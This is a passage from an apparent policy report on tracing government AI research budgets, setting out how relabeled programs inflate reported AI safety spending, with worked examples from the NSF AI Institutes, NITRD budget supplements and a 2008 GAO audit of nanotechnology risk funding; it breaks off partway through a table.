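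The most common mistake is probably checking too soon. Agencies can rarely add new rules to a grant once funding has begun, so a changed call affects only later awards. Suppose the invented cybersecurity program gives five-year grants and replaces a fifth of them each year. It adds safety to its review criteria, and the first grants under those criteria start a year later. Because 80% of its grants would then date from before the change, an analyst could wrongly conclude that the new label meant nothing. The new grants would make up 40% of the program after two years and 60% after three. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to make more grants that last five years or longer, which would lengthen the delay.

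## How to trace a program through its budget lines

To test whether a new label changed a program's work, an analyst first has to identify the program and find out how much money it was already receiving. Officials rarely announce these details, but an analyst can usually piece them together from public documents. These may come from several years and agencies, and the program may have a different name in each.

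A trace takes seven steps:

1. Record the claim: the date, the amount, the years it covers, and words such as "new" or "additional". Leave a blank for anything the officials didn't give.
2. List the components, with an amount for each if there is one.
3. Find an identifier for each component that will survive a change of name, such as a grant number or budget code.
4. Search the three to five years before the claim for predecessors, including earlier calls for proposals, earlier awards and earlier announcements of the same sum.
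5. Enter requested, enacted and actual amounts in separate columns, and note which document each one came from.
6. Mark each component as continuing, expanded, new, re-announced or undetermined.
7. Publish the evidence for each mark, so that other people can check it.

The search goes back three to five years because many research grants last about that long. An agency that was already funding the work when it made the claim probably made an award or opened a call within that period.

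Analysts should be willing to mark components as undetermined. Failing to find a predecessor doesn't prove that a program is new, since the analyst may have searched for the wrong name. The UK's October 2026 package includes £418 million of unclear origin, much of which would get this mark.

It can be worth checking later budget documents for details that were missing at first. In 2018 DARPA didn't say how many years its $2 billion AI Next campaign would cover. NITRD later said in a budget supplement that the campaign would end in fiscal 2024. If it began in fiscal 2019, it lasted six years and averaged at least $333 million a year. DARPA's total reported AI budget for fiscal 2021 was $412 million, so the campaign may have covered most of the agency's AI research.

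### Identifiers that survive a new name

Officials can easily change a program's title, so it is safer to follow a number.

| Identifier | Where to find it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US defense program element and project numbers | Research budget books that the Pentagon publishes with each request | Classified work, and some small programs within a project |
| NSF solicitation number | The call for proposals on NSF's website | The amounts that NSF finally awarded |
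| NSF award number | NSF's online award search | Money that a partner agency pays directly |
| Assistance listing number | SAM.gov for the listing, USAspending.gov for the awards | Which program within a broad listing made the award |
| UK grant reference | UKRI's Gateway to Research database | Whether the fund behind the grant grew |
| EU topic code and grant number | The EU's Funding and Tenders Portal and its CORDIS database | National funding for the same work |

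Grant numbers are the most reliable identifier for tracing a program, because an agency normally keeps the same number for the life of a grant. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024) lists award 2019786 for a physics institute launched in 2020 and award 2229876 for a cybersecurity institute launched in 2023. The first two digits are the fiscal year of the proposal, so the cybersecurity institute's researchers applied in fiscal year 2022.

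Other identifiers are less stable or less precise. A defense program element number, such as DARPA's 0602303E, includes a digit for the stage of research, so a program that moves from applied research to advanced development gets a new number. An EU topic code includes the year of the call, so a follow-up call gets a new code. Assistance listings rarely change, but one listing can cover a whole division of an agency. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), a call for proposals, cites 12 listings for one program, including the one for all of NSF's computer science directorate.

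Grant references could help show whether the UK's £31 million responsible AI consortium, part of the June 2023 package, continued the earlier Trustworthy Autonomous Systems program. An analyst could look up the consortium in Gateway to Research and compare its dates, aims and investigators with those of the earlier program's grants.

### The claim of $140 million for responsible AI

The US National AI Research Institutes show how the steps work. Each institute is a group of universities and other organizations that receives several years of federal money for AI research. Since 2020, officials have announced rounds of these awards under at least three headings.

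On May 4, 2023, the White House published a list of AI actions titled *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation*. The first item, "new investments to power responsible American AI research", said NSF was announcing $140 million to launch seven new institutes. This would bring the total to 25, which implies that 18 already existed. The White House didn't give an amount for each institute or the number of years the money would cover.

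*NSF Announces $140 Million Investment In Seven Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, published by TRAILS, one of the seven, puts the funding at up to $20 million per institute over five years. Seven grants of $20 million would total $140 million, so each institute must be getting about the maximum. That averages $4 million a year for each institute and $28 million a year for all seven.

NSF published the list of components in its own announcement:

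| Institute | Research | Funders |
|---|---|---|
| TRAILS | Trust in AI, and the policies and public participation that could support it | NSF, NIST |
| ACTION | AI agents that defend computer networks | NSF, Department of Homeland Security, IBM |
| AI-CLIMATE | Farming, forestry and carbon accounting | Department of Agriculture |
| ARNI | Links between AI and the brain | NSF, Department of Defense |
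| AI-SDM | Decisions in disasters and public health | NSF |
| INVITE | Software that helps children persist and work together | NSF, Department of Education |
| AI4ExceptionalEd | Speech and language screening for children | NSF, Department of Education |

An analyst who searched only NSF's awards could miss a seventh of the $140 million, because the Department of Agriculture pays for AI-CLIMATE. IBM is a partner in ACTION, so the total may also include some private money.

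Only TRAILS belongs to NSF's "Trustworthy AI" theme, so the trustworthy AI share is about $20 million, or 14%. Counting security research would add ACTION and bring the total to $40 million, though NITRD would normally class AI for network defense as cybersecurity. Also adding AI-SDM, which aims to help officials make "robust" and "trustworthy" decisions, would raise the share to 43%. The other four institutes study farms and forests, the brain, and children's education. A Pentagon official said the brain research would help produce "more capable and trustworthy AI", a description that could apply to almost any AI research.

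The White House has a better argument for using the word "responsible", because the law behind the program requires the institutes to address the ethical, societal, safety and security implications of AI research, according to the National Science and Technology Council. Every institute may therefore do some relevant work. But these documents don't list how much is spent on it, and an institute that screens children's speech would still spend most of its money on other work.

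### Earlier rounds of the same program

The search for predecessors turns up the same $140 million in an NSF call for proposals from almost 19 months earlier. The call, NSF 22-502, opened on October 8, 2021, and planned seven awards on the same six themes as the institutes announced in 2023. Full proposals were due by May 13, 2022. NSF had therefore chosen the topics long before the White House presented the awards as responsible AI.

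An NSF call lists the call it replaces and any call that later replaced it. NSF 22-502 replaced NSF 20-604 and was later replaced by NSF 23-610, so an analyst can follow the series without relying on the program's title. An analyst can also check the revision notes. In the notes to the 2021 call, NSF wrote that the themes were new and that it had revised the review criteria to stress foundational AI research, but it didn't mention a shift toward responsible AI.

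The program began in 2020, under President Trump. The White House's *The Trump Administration Is Investing $1 Billion in Research Institutes* announced the first seven institutes alongside several quantum research centers as investments in "industries of the future". The AI institutes were to get $140 million over five years, the same amount that the Biden White House announced in 2023. The award numbers show that the two announcements cover different institutes, though an analyst could easily mistake the second for a repeat of the first.

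The Trump White House expected further rounds to bring the total above $300 million by the following summer. In 2021 NSF announced $220 million for 11 more institutes, which brought the total to $360 million. The 2023 round raised it to $500 million, in line with NSF's statement that year that it and its partners had invested "close to half a billion dollars".

The label "trustworthy AI" was also used from the beginning. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021) lists a 2020 institute on weather, climate and oceans under that theme. The institute received $5.2 million in fiscal 2020.

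NSF noted that one of the seven institutes, AI4ExceptionalEd, "was previously announced in January 2023". The White House left this out of its shorter version.

The heading changed again in 2025, when NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and a coordinating hub "to secure American leadership in AI". Three of the five were renewals of institutes from 2020. NSF said so in the entry for each one and described the group in a newsletter as "new and continuing" institutes. Capital One and Intel were partners in the round, so its total may include private money.

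### The annual budget line

NITRD has published a separate budget table for the NSF-led institutes in each annual supplement since the fiscal 2022 edition. Each edition gives the actual amount for one year, the enacted amount for the next and the request for the year after, so an analyst needs three editions to follow a single year from request to actual amount. The figures below come from the National Science and Technology Council for the 2022 edition and from NITRD for the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions.

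| Fiscal year | Requested | Enacted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Before the first table | Before the first table | $33.6m |
| 2021 | Before the first table | $74.4m | $96.2m |
| 2022 | $68.1m | $73.3m | $77.9m |
| 2023 | $98.4m | $91.9m | $118.5m |
| 2024 | $110.1m | $69.0m | Not in these editions |
| 2025 | $72.3m | Not in these editions | Not in these editions |

The latest edition is misleading on its own because it lists an actual amount for 2023 and an enacted amount for 2024. It shows $118.5 million for 2023, $69.0 million for 2024 and $72.3 million for 2025, an apparent cut of 42% followed by a slight recovery. Enacted amounts fell by 25% from 2023 to 2024. In all three years that have both figures, the actual amount was between 6% and 29% higher than the enacted one, so the final figure for 2024 may be above $69.0 million.

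Most of the remaining fall seems to come from how agencies pay for long awards. An agency can commit several years of funding at once and charge all of it to the current year. The university then spends the money over the following years, while the agency's table shows little or nothing for that institute.

The Department of Agriculture funds five of the institutes. Congress had enacted $20 million for them in 2023, or $4 million each, but the actual figure was $40 million. The National Science and Technology Council published separate amounts for at least two of the five. AI-CLIMATE got $8 million in 2023, nothing in 2024 and a request for $4 million in 2025. AgAID, an institute for farm labor and decision support, got $8 million, then $4 million, then nothing. Each institute's total is $12 million over three years, or the program's usual $4 million a year.

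So the department probably paid for two years at once in 2023. Its part of the line then fell from $40 million to $8 million, which accounts for about two-thirds of the drop in the total. NSF's own enacted amount hardly changed, at $52.0 million in 2023 and $52.3 million in 2024.

The council's 2022 edition shows earlier cases of the same thing. ICICLE, an institute on computing infrastructure, is listed at $12 million in 2021 and nothing in 2022. Another institute, the Molecule Maker Lab, is listed at $7.5 million, $0.5 million and $4 million in successive years. Each institute's total is $12 million, which equals three years of funding at the usual rate. An analyst who saw only ICICLE's 2022 figure might think NSF had closed it after a year.

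The timing of funding rounds also matters. Agencies charged large sums in 2021 and 2023, when NSF announced new groups of institutes. NSF's next *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* call covered only astronomy for awards in fiscal 2024 and left the other themes until 2025.

A rough calculation supports the view that the institutes weren't short of money. There were 7 institutes in 2020, 18 in 2021 and 2022, and 25 in 2023 and 2024. At $4 million a year each, they would have needed $372 million over the five years. The actual amounts through 2023 and the enacted amount for 2024 total $395 million. The calculation ignores any astronomy institute from the 2024 round and differences between awards, but it gives no evidence that agencies had fallen behind on their commitments.

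The program may still have grown less than the administration wanted. The request for 2024 was $110.1 million, and the enacted amount was 37% lower. That shortfall could have reduced the number of new awards without cutting funding for existing institutes. To find a cut to an existing institute, an analyst would need to compare the total it was promised with the total it received over the life of its award.

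Readers can also mistake requested funding for actual spending. In introducing its 2024 edition, NITRD wrote that agencies "now invest approximately $110 million" in 25 institutes. That figure matches the 2024 request, which was much higher than the enacted amount.

To extend the line past 2025, an analyst can check later NITRD supplements and the individual award pages. The National Science Foundation's fiscal 2027 request also has a summary table for administration priorities and cross-division research, which may cover NSF's share.

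### Marking the $140 million

All of the $140 million was for a further round of a continuing program. The first institutes dated from 2020, and NSF had opened the call for this round in 2021 with the same total. A published record of the marks could look like this:

| Component | Mark | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six institutes, about $120m | Continuing program, new awards | The 2021 call has the same themes, number of awards and total | NSF made the awards subject to available funds |
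| AI4ExceptionalEd, about $20m | Re-announced | NSF dates the earlier announcement to January 2023 | The institute's exact amount |

Someone could reasonably mark the six institutes as "expanded", because the network grew from 18 institutes to 25 and NSF hadn't guaranteed the money in 2021. The annual line also grew, from $73.3 million enacted in 2022 to $91.9 million in 2023, but that $18.6 million increase is far less than $140 million. On the stricter baseline for new money, the announcement added nothing to the plan NSF had published in 2021.

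The White House came close to rebadging the program. It put the next round under a new heading, responsible AI, and called the money a new investment, though only about a seventh of it was for the trustworthy AI theme. But the institutes themselves were new, and officials disclosed the existing network. They also listed the main subjects, including agriculture and education, in the same paragraph of the announcement.

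### Where a trace can go wrong

Budget offices sometimes merge or split the lines that an analyst is following. NITRD's *Supplemental Budgets* lists such changes to its categories from 2017 to 2024. In 2017 and 2018, NITRD broke up a category for human-computer interaction and information management. The robotics research went to a new robotics category, the information management research to one for large-scale data, and the rest to a category for human interaction with computers. NITRD renamed the robotics category in 2019. An analyst who followed only the original name would conclude that the research had ended. Analysts can avoid this mistake by adding up all the old lines before the change and all the new ones after it.

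An office can also rewrite a budget line's description but keep its name or code. For fiscal 2023, NITRD updated the definitions of most of its categories but renamed only one. The headings around a program can change even faster. The weather institute was under "Trustworthy AI" in the 2022 edition of the NITRD supplement. A year later it was under "Tackling Climate Change", in a part of the supplement that matched programs to the administration's priorities. The supplement linked Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, a program that inspects AI models for hidden attacks, to the aim to "grow our inclusive 21st-century digital economy". An analyst should save each year's text and compare the descriptions as well as the amounts.

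Keyword searches can also miss relevant work when an agency adopts new terms. NSF now has a page called NSF's *Super Intelligence*, which describes the agency as a major funder of "SI research". Someone searching NSF's website for current work on trustworthy AI would need to try that term too.

Some programs are too small to have their own budget line. The council's 2022 edition gives yearly amounts for each institute, but the tables in the later editions give only totals for each agency. In the council's 2024 list of institutes, many NSF-funded entries link to an award page but omit yearly amounts, while the entries for AI-CLIMATE and AgAID give yearly amounts but no award number. Money that moves between agencies can also be missing from the tables. The Department of Transportation had committed funds to the program by 2021, but its column in the table shows zero because nobody had assigned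 the money to an institute.

A table's coverage can also change from year to year. The council's 2022 edition has columns for four agencies, and the 2023 edition has six. Between the two, the figure for fiscal 2021 rose from $74.4 million to $96.2 million. Of that $21.8 million increase, $14 million came from agencies that weren't in the earlier table. The council also gave a wider total of $108.3 million for 2022, which included institutes run by the Air Force and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Comparing that total with the $110.1 million request for 2024 would hide a 62% increase in the request for NSF-led institutes, the only ones the 2024 figure covers.

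Military research causes the largest gaps. Until the 2023 edition, NITRD's tables left out the Pentagon's direct spending on AI because those figures weren't public. When the Pentagon began to report them, the total for all computing research rose from a request of $7.8 billion for 2022 to $9.6 billion for 2023. NITRD attributed the increase to the new AI figures and to electronics research that DARPA hadn't reported before. These additions total about $1.4 billion, or three-quarters of the increase.

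Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* notes that even the newer figures leave out classified programs. Some of those programs may study how to make military AI more reliable or harder to attack. An analyst can't trace that work and should record it as missing rather than zero.

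## What rebadging does to reported growth in safety funding

The marks from a trace show how much of a reported increase is older spending with a new label, so an analyst can use them to correct the growth rate. The correction can be large, as in the example below, where it reduces growth from 300% to 38%.

### Where a reported increase comes from

Suppose a government reports safety spending of 20 million in one year and 80 million four years later. The rise of 60 million can be broken down like this:

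**Reported rise = growth in lines already counted + new lines + growth in relabeled lines + earlier spending of relabeled lines − lines dropped**

Relabeled budget lines add their full second-year amount to the reported rise in safety funding because the first year's total left them out. Suppose a government spent 38 million on these lines in the first year, when it counted them as cybersecurity, and 40 million in the second, when it counted them as safety. They add 40 million to the reported rise, of which 38 million is relabeled spending and only 2 million is new.

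| Budget lines | First year | Second year | Effect on reported total | Added spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already counted as safety | 20 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Relabeled | 38, under other headings | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| New | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **20 reported, 58 in all** | **80** | **60** | **22** |

Of the 60 million rise, 22 million is added spending. The other 38 million was already being spent on the relabeled lines before they were relabeled, and it's the only part of the rise that the label created. Because the original total was only 20 million, that 38 million accounts for 190 of the 300 percentage points of growth.

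To get a meaningful growth rate, an analyst has to count the same activities in both years, which gives a constant-scope series. The narrow scope excludes the relabeled lines from both years, and spending grows by 100%, from 20 million to 40 million. The wide scope includes them in both years, and spending grows by about 38%, from 58 million to 80 million. The reported 300% comes from using the narrow scope for the first year and the wide scope for the second.

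The wide scope is better if the relabeled budget lines pay for safety research, such as methods of making AI models robust against attack. In that case, the government was already spending much more on safety than it had reported. The narrow scope is better if the lines pay for ordinary network security. The wide scope gives a lower growth rate despite slightly more added spending, 22 million against 20 million, because its starting total is much higher.

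Budget lines dropped from the total need the same care. If a program ended, the fall is real. If it continues under a heading that no longer includes the word "safety", as the American and British institutes do, the reported total falls by the amount previously counted for it, even though nobody has cut its funding.

Relabeling creates a single jump in reported spending. If the government reports 84 million the year after, growth for that year is 5%, which is accurate because both totals include the relabeled lines. But any comparison that spans the relabeling year includes the jump. Over the four years in the example, reported spending grows by an average of 41% a year, compared with 19% on the narrow scope and 8% on the wide one.

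The office that publishes the total can easily prevent this by reporting one year under both definitions, in this case 20 million under the old one and 58 million under the new one. Readers can then use the first figure to measure growth up to that year and the second to measure growth after it.

### Overstated shares and safety-to-capability ratios

Rebadging also affects safety's share of all AI research funding, which analysts often use to judge safety funding. Suppose total funding in the example rises from 1,000 million to 1,022 million, solely because 22 million is added to safety. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all other funding goes to capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more.

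| Scope | Safety share of all AI research | Capability spending for each 1 million of safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | Rises from 2.0% to 7.8% | Falls from 49 million to 12 million |
| Wide | Rises from 5.8% to 7.8% | Falls from 16 million to 12 million |
| Narrow | Rises from 2.0% to 3.9% | Falls from 49 million to 25 million |

The safety share roughly doubled under the narrow scope and rose by about a third under the wide scope, although it seems to have almost quadrupled.

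The ratio of safety to capability spending is even more sensitive to rebadging than the share is, because moving a budget line from capability to safety raises the numerator and lowers the denominator. If safety spending is *S*, capability spending is *C* and the line costs *m*, the ratio goes from *S/C* to *(S + m)/(C − m)*. Spending *m* of new money on safety would raise it only to *(S + m)/C*. With 50 million for safety and 100 million for capability, the ratio is 0.50. Funding another 10 million of safety research raises it to 0.60, but relabeling 10 million of capability research raises it to 0.67. An official judged on this ratio would get a better result from relabeling than from funding new work.

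Reported capability spending also falls, from 980 million to 942 million. A reader could take this as evidence that the government is shifting its priorities, although no capability researcher has lost any money.

Overstatement does not distort the growth rate if the true amount is always the same fraction of the reported amount, because that fraction cancels out. For example, an agency may count a whole program as safety research every year, although the true share is always 40%. If reported spending rises from 100 million to 120 million, true spending rises from 40 million to 48 million, and both increases are 20%. The reported level is still too high, and so is the reported increase in money, which is 20 million instead of 8 million.

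Reported growth in total safety spending reliably matches true growth only if the same constant fraction of every program counted is safety work. Suppose a government counts as safety spending 50 million a year of cybersecurity research, of which 20 million is safety work, along with a genuine safety program that grows from 10 million to 20 million. Reported spending rises 17%, from 60 million to 70 million, while true safety spending rises 33%, from 30 million to 40 million, so the reported figures understate the growth rate.

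The fraction of a program counted as safety spending may also change. If grantees in a cybersecurity program gradually take up research on AI, true safety spending can rise without any increase in the program's budget. The agency can also report more safety spending for the same work by raising its estimate of how much of the program counts. Both may have affected the American figures.

### Breaks in the federal AI research series

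The US government's figures for AI research have several of these problems. NITRD, which began the series with the fiscal 2020 budget request, divides the total into "core AI", research mainly about AI, and an "AI crosscut", AI work within projects on other subjects, such as robotics or medical data.

The chart in the 2020–2024 progress report starts with a 2018 figure that leaves out the crosscut. The fiscal 2024 figure includes $1,789.0 million of core AI and $1,188.5 million of crosscut, so measuring growth between the two compares part of the research with all of it. The crosscut was 44% of the civilian total in 2019. If its share was the same in 2018, the complete figure for that year would be nearly 80% higher than the one in the chart.

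The next break came in the fiscal 2023 edition, when NITRD added the Pentagon's AI research. The first figure in the series, a request for $973.5 million, covered only civilian agencies, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Report Increases Focus on AI* (2019). Michael Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer, put military investment at nearly $1 billion more, though that included projects to deploy AI as well as research. Analysts warned in Federal Budget IQ's *R&D in IT and Artificial Intelligence* that the wider coverage made year-to-year comparisons "a challenge" and that some of the increase came from better reporting. The change is easy to miss because NITRD still introduces the series as "nondefense" on a page that lists several military agencies.

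The White House used the total from that year as evidence of its commitment to safety. In a letter to Congress that opens the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022), Arati Prabhakar, then director of the White House science office, wrote that a $1.8 billion rise in the request for computing research emphasized the administration's "commitment to robust, safe, secure, and privacy-preserving machine learning". But some of that rise came from the wider coverage. As with relabeled lines, research already under way looks like growth when it first enters the total. The letter also refers to all computing research, including supercomputers and wireless networks, so even the new spending was mostly for other purposes.

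The table below shows how much these two breaks matter. It uses 2019 instead of 2018 because the 2019 figures include both parts. The first row repeats the mistake of omitting the crosscut from the starting figure.

| Comparison | 2019, actual | 2024, enacted | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI in 2019, core and crosscut in 2024 | $628m | $2,978m | 374% |
| Core and crosscut in both years | $1,115m | $2,978m | 167% |
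| Core and crosscut, civilian agencies only | $1,115m | $2,263m | 103% |

So the same tables can yield a growth figure of 374% or 103%. Only the last row covers the same agencies and both kinds of research in every year.

### The choice of baseline

Reported growth also depends on whether the new request is compared with the previous year's request or with the amount enacted. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President’s FY2021 Budget* (2020) puts the civilian AI request for 2021 at $1,502.5 million. That was 54.3% more than the administration had requested for 2020, but only 34.4% more than the amount enacted, because Congress had provided more than the request. The supplement's introduction and overview give only the higher percentage, while its budget analysis on page 12 gives both. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* gives both in one sentence.

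The gap was wider three years later. NITRD announced a 19.2% increase in AI research for fiscal 2024, apparently by comparing the new request with the previous one. The new request of $3,085.8 million was 4.6% more than the $2,949.2 million enacted for 2023, and 1% less than the $3,121.9 million agencies finally had that year.

Comparing two budget requests shows how an administration's plans have changed, but not how much more research the government is paying for. To measure that, an analyst needs final figures for both years, or the closest figures available.

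### The best comparable series

The longest consistent series from these tables covers only civilian agencies and includes both core and crosscut in every year. The first two rows below come from the National Science and Technology Council's 2021 edition, the 2023 row from its *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President’s FY2025 Budget* (2024), and the rest from its *Supplement to the President’s FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), after subtracting the Pentagon and DARPA. An analyst could add 2021 and 2022 from the agency rows in the intervening editions.

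| Fiscal year | Stage | Core AI | Crosscut | Civilian total | Total without NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Actual | $628m | $487m | $1,115m | $928m |
| 2020 | Enacted | $655m | $463m | $1,118m | $924m |
| 2023 | Actual | $1,338m | $1,133m | $2,471m | $1,399m |
| 2024 | Actual | $1,477m | $1,550m | $3,027m | $1,757m |
| 2025 | Estimated | $1,599m | $1,733m | $3,332m | $2,067m |
| 2026 | Requested | $1,252m | $935m | $2,187m | $1,439m |

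Where the council identifies supplemental money, which Congress provides outside the regular budget, the table leaves it out. Earlier editions list this money separately, while the latest one adds it to the main figures. The money is also hard to date, because one edition lists the Food and Drug Administration's supplements of $47.5 million and $4.9 million under 2023 and 2024, and the next lists them under 2024 and 2025. None of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

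Civilian AI research tripled between 2019 and 2025 on this measure. Even so, the series has some weak points.

One is in the first two rows, which seem to show that nothing changed. ARPA-E, an Energy Department agency that funds experimental energy technology, reported $170 million of AI research in 2019 and none in 2020, while the other agencies' combined total rose by $174 million. The council doesn't explain whether ARPA-E's AI projects had ended or the agency had stopped counting them as AI. The flat total is right if the projects had ended, but if ARPA-E was still spending the same amount on them, spending on civilian AI research grew by about 16% that year.

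A larger problem is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which accounts for almost half of the growth since 2019. Most of its AI research is counted in the crosscut, as a share of programs on subjects such as medical data. NIH seems to estimate that share once for each edition and apply it to all three years in the table. AI is 6.7% of NIH's research on large-scale data in every year of the 2021 edition, 30.5% in every year of the 2025 edition, and 40.3% in every year of the 2026 edition. NIH's other large categories follow the same pattern.

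Fiscal 2024 appears in both of the last two editions, so comparing them shows the effect of the new AI share with little else changing. Between the enacted and actual figures, NIH's budget for large-scale data research rose by 1%, from $1,311 million to $1,328 million, while the AI research within it rose by 34%, from $400 million to $535 million. The new share also applies to the 2026 request, made before NIH had chosen most of the new projects, which suggests that the method of estimating had changed. Some projects may also have turned out to use more AI than NIH expected.

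As explained above, the fixed share does not distort growth rates within a single edition, but joining two editions with different shares can. If NIH had used its 2019 shares in 2025, its crosscut would have been about $210 million instead of $976 million. The difference is roughly a third of the rise in the civilian total.

Some of the third of the growth that comes from the change in NIH's shares must be real, because medical researchers took up machine learning in large numbers during these years. But the tables don't separate the real increase from a more generous estimate of the share. Civilian AI research grew by 199% between 2019 and 2025 if all of the change in NIH's shares is real, and by about 130% if none of it is. Without NIH, the growth is 123%.

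Other agencies may also have revised what they count. The Energy Department listed no AI research within its cybersecurity programs in the 2024 enacted figures, but $38 million in the actual figures for the same year. New awards, wider reporting, or both could explain the difference.

The last row shows the budget request for 2026, not a cut that took place. The request is 34% below the 2025 estimate but only 17% below the 2025 request, which is the fairer comparison. Congress has since passed its own 2026 budgets, which the table doesn't include.

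### AI research is not safety research

None of these figures measure spending on AI safety. NITRD has no category for it, and the total includes research on crops, dementia and highways.

Safety programs can end while total AI research funding rises. The request for fiscal 2025 would have increased AI research funding across all agencies by $339 million, or 11%, from the amount enacted for 2024. It would have reduced DARPA's AI research funding by $33 million, which the National Science and Technology Council attributes to the completion of five programs. The five included Assured Autonomy, the safety program that began in 2017, and Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. Treating the total as a measure of safety funding would therefore show an 11% increase in a year when two of the clearest examples of federal safety research were ending.

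### Reporting a range

An analyst can rarely classify every line, so a single growth rate usually gives a false impression of precision. It's better to calculate the rate twice, first treating each undetermined line as new and then as a continuing program that already had its current budget.

Suppose the analyst in the first example can't tell whether 10 million of the 15 million in new lines had a predecessor under another name. If it had none, the results don't change. If it had one, that 10 million moves to the relabeled lines. The first-year total on the wide scope then becomes 68 million, and the second-year total on the narrow scope becomes 30 million.

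| Scope | Growth if the 10 million is new | Growth if it is continuing | Added spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 38% | 18% | 12 to 22 million |
| Narrow | 100% | 50% | 10 to 20 million |

The lower figures assume that the predecessor was no larger than the current program. If it was larger, growth under the wide scope would be even lower.

The two rows should stay separate. Whether a program counts as safety research depends on the definition used, so more evidence about its budget won't settle that question, though an old grant notice might show whether the program is new. Merging the rows into one range of 18% to 100% would hide whether the spread comes from disagreement about definitions or about facts. The midpoint of a range isn't a good estimate either, because there is no reason to assume that an undetermined line is half new. Error rates from audits of similar labels in other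 fields could help an analyst judge which end is more likely, but they don't replace tracing the program itself.

For a single announcement, an analyst can report a range for the amount of new money instead of a growth rate. The UK's October 2026 package included £415 million for security, of which the government called only £120 million "additional". On the broad definition of safety, the package therefore contains between £120 million and £415 million of new safety money.

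The American request for fiscal 2025 shows how wide a range can be when agencies describe their spending only briefly. The council explains the main changes at agencies whose total computing budgets were to change by more than $10 million, and five of its explanations mention work that could be safety research.

| Agency | Change in AI research | Reason given | Safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
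| National Nuclear Security Administration | +$30.0m | Computing power for testing AI systems for security and safety risks | Yes |
| NIST | +$43.5m | An AI initiative in the President's budget | Undetermined |
| Energy Department | +$28.8m | Trustworthy AI, privacy technology, AI for science and fellowships | Partly |
| Department of Homeland Security | +$16m | Security of AI, other software and data | Partly |
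| DARPA | −$32.8m | Five programs ending, at least two of them on safety | Partly |

Counting only the first increase and all of DARPA's decrease gives a fall of about $3 million. Counting all four increases and none of the decrease gives a rise of $118 million, or 35% of the growth in the AI total. This range excludes smaller changes and a large increase at the National Science Foundation that the council explained without mentioning safety.

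These figures were requests, so the analyst would have to repeat the calculation once agencies had their money. NIST requested the largest increase in the table, from $41.3 million to $84.8 million for core AI research. The National Science and Technology Council now estimates that NIST received $47.1 million in 2025, so it did not get most of that increase.

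## What audits of relabeled spending found in other fields

No public auditor appears to have measured how much of a government's AI safety spending is rebadged. In the United States, an auditor would first have to calculate the total, because NITRD has no category for AI safety. The best measurements of rebadging come from other fields where governments report spending under a popular heading.

The closest parallel is US research on the risks of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. Like much public research on AI safety, this research was a small part of a much larger effort to promote the technology. Government auditors checked the reported spending project by project for fiscal 2006 and again for 2010.

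### The 2008 audit of nanotechnology risk research

In fiscal 2006, 13 agencies in the National Nanotechnology Initiative put about $1.3 billion into nanotechnology research. They reported $37.7 million of this, or 3%, as research on environmental, health and safety risks, including whether particles small enough to enter cells could be toxic. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, had questioned the accuracy of the figures for risk research, and members of Congress asked for an audit.

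GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) covers the five agencies that accounted for 96% of the reported risk funding. The auditors used the government's own definition, which required a project's "primary purpose" to be understanding and addressing the technology's potential risks. Team members independently reviewed the 119 projects, using abstracts and grant applications. If a project looked doubtful, they asked the agency about it and changed their judgment when the answer supported the agency's classification.

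GAO's auditors concluded that 22 of the 119 projects were not primarily about risk. Those projects had received $6.5 million of the $37 million that the five agencies reported to the auditors, or about 18%, which GAO rounded to 20% in its summary.

Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to deal with some other hazard. NSF had funded better filters for water and gases, and ways to clean up contaminated soil. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) had counted research on sensors that detect toxic gases. Such projects may well make people safer, but they don't show whether nanomaterials themselves are dangerous.

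The errors were concentrated at NSF, which funded 20 of the 22 projects. Those 20 made up 30% of the money NSF had reported as risk research. The share was under 1% at the other four agencies combined, so the overall figure of 18% mostly reflects NSF's errors.

Many of the misclassified projects were older than the category they were reported under. Until fiscal 2004, the government sorted nanotechnology research into nine "grand challenges", one of which was improving the environment. In 2005 it switched to seven new categories. One included research on risk, but none was for environmental uses. Program managers told GAO that they had put these projects under risk because no other category fit better. A soil cleanup project could therefore be reclassified as safety research halfway through its grant without any change in the work. The auditors blamed the categories and a lack of guidance,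 and didn't accuse the agencies of trying to mislead anyone.

The official figure also left out some relevant research, so the $30.5 million that passed the audit is not a complete count of useful risk research. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no research budget of its own for nanotechnology, but between 2004 and 2007 it used operating funds for 15 projects on health risks, including whether particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. NIH was learning from its drug delivery work how nanomaterials affect the body, but it reported that work elsewhere because risk wasn't the main purpose.

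### A stricter count of the same research

In April 2008 Andrew Maynard, chief science adviser to a nanotechnology project at the Wilson Center, gave Congress a much lower estimate. He had previously worked at NIOSH and co-chaired the government's working group on nanotechnology risks. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, Maynard (2008) graded 246 projects listed in the government's new strategy for risk research by their relevance to risk.

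| Relevance | What the research is about | Example from the list |
|---|---|---|
| High | Specifically the health, environmental or safety effects of nanotechnology | Whether carbon nanotubes damage the lungs |
| Substantial | Applications or basic science, with substantial and explicit relevance to risk | Nanoparticles that deliver drugs to solid tumors |
| Some | Applications or basic science, with some relevance to risk | A glucose sensor |
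| Marginal | Applications or basic science that adds a little to knowledge of risk | The National High Magnetic Field Laboratory |

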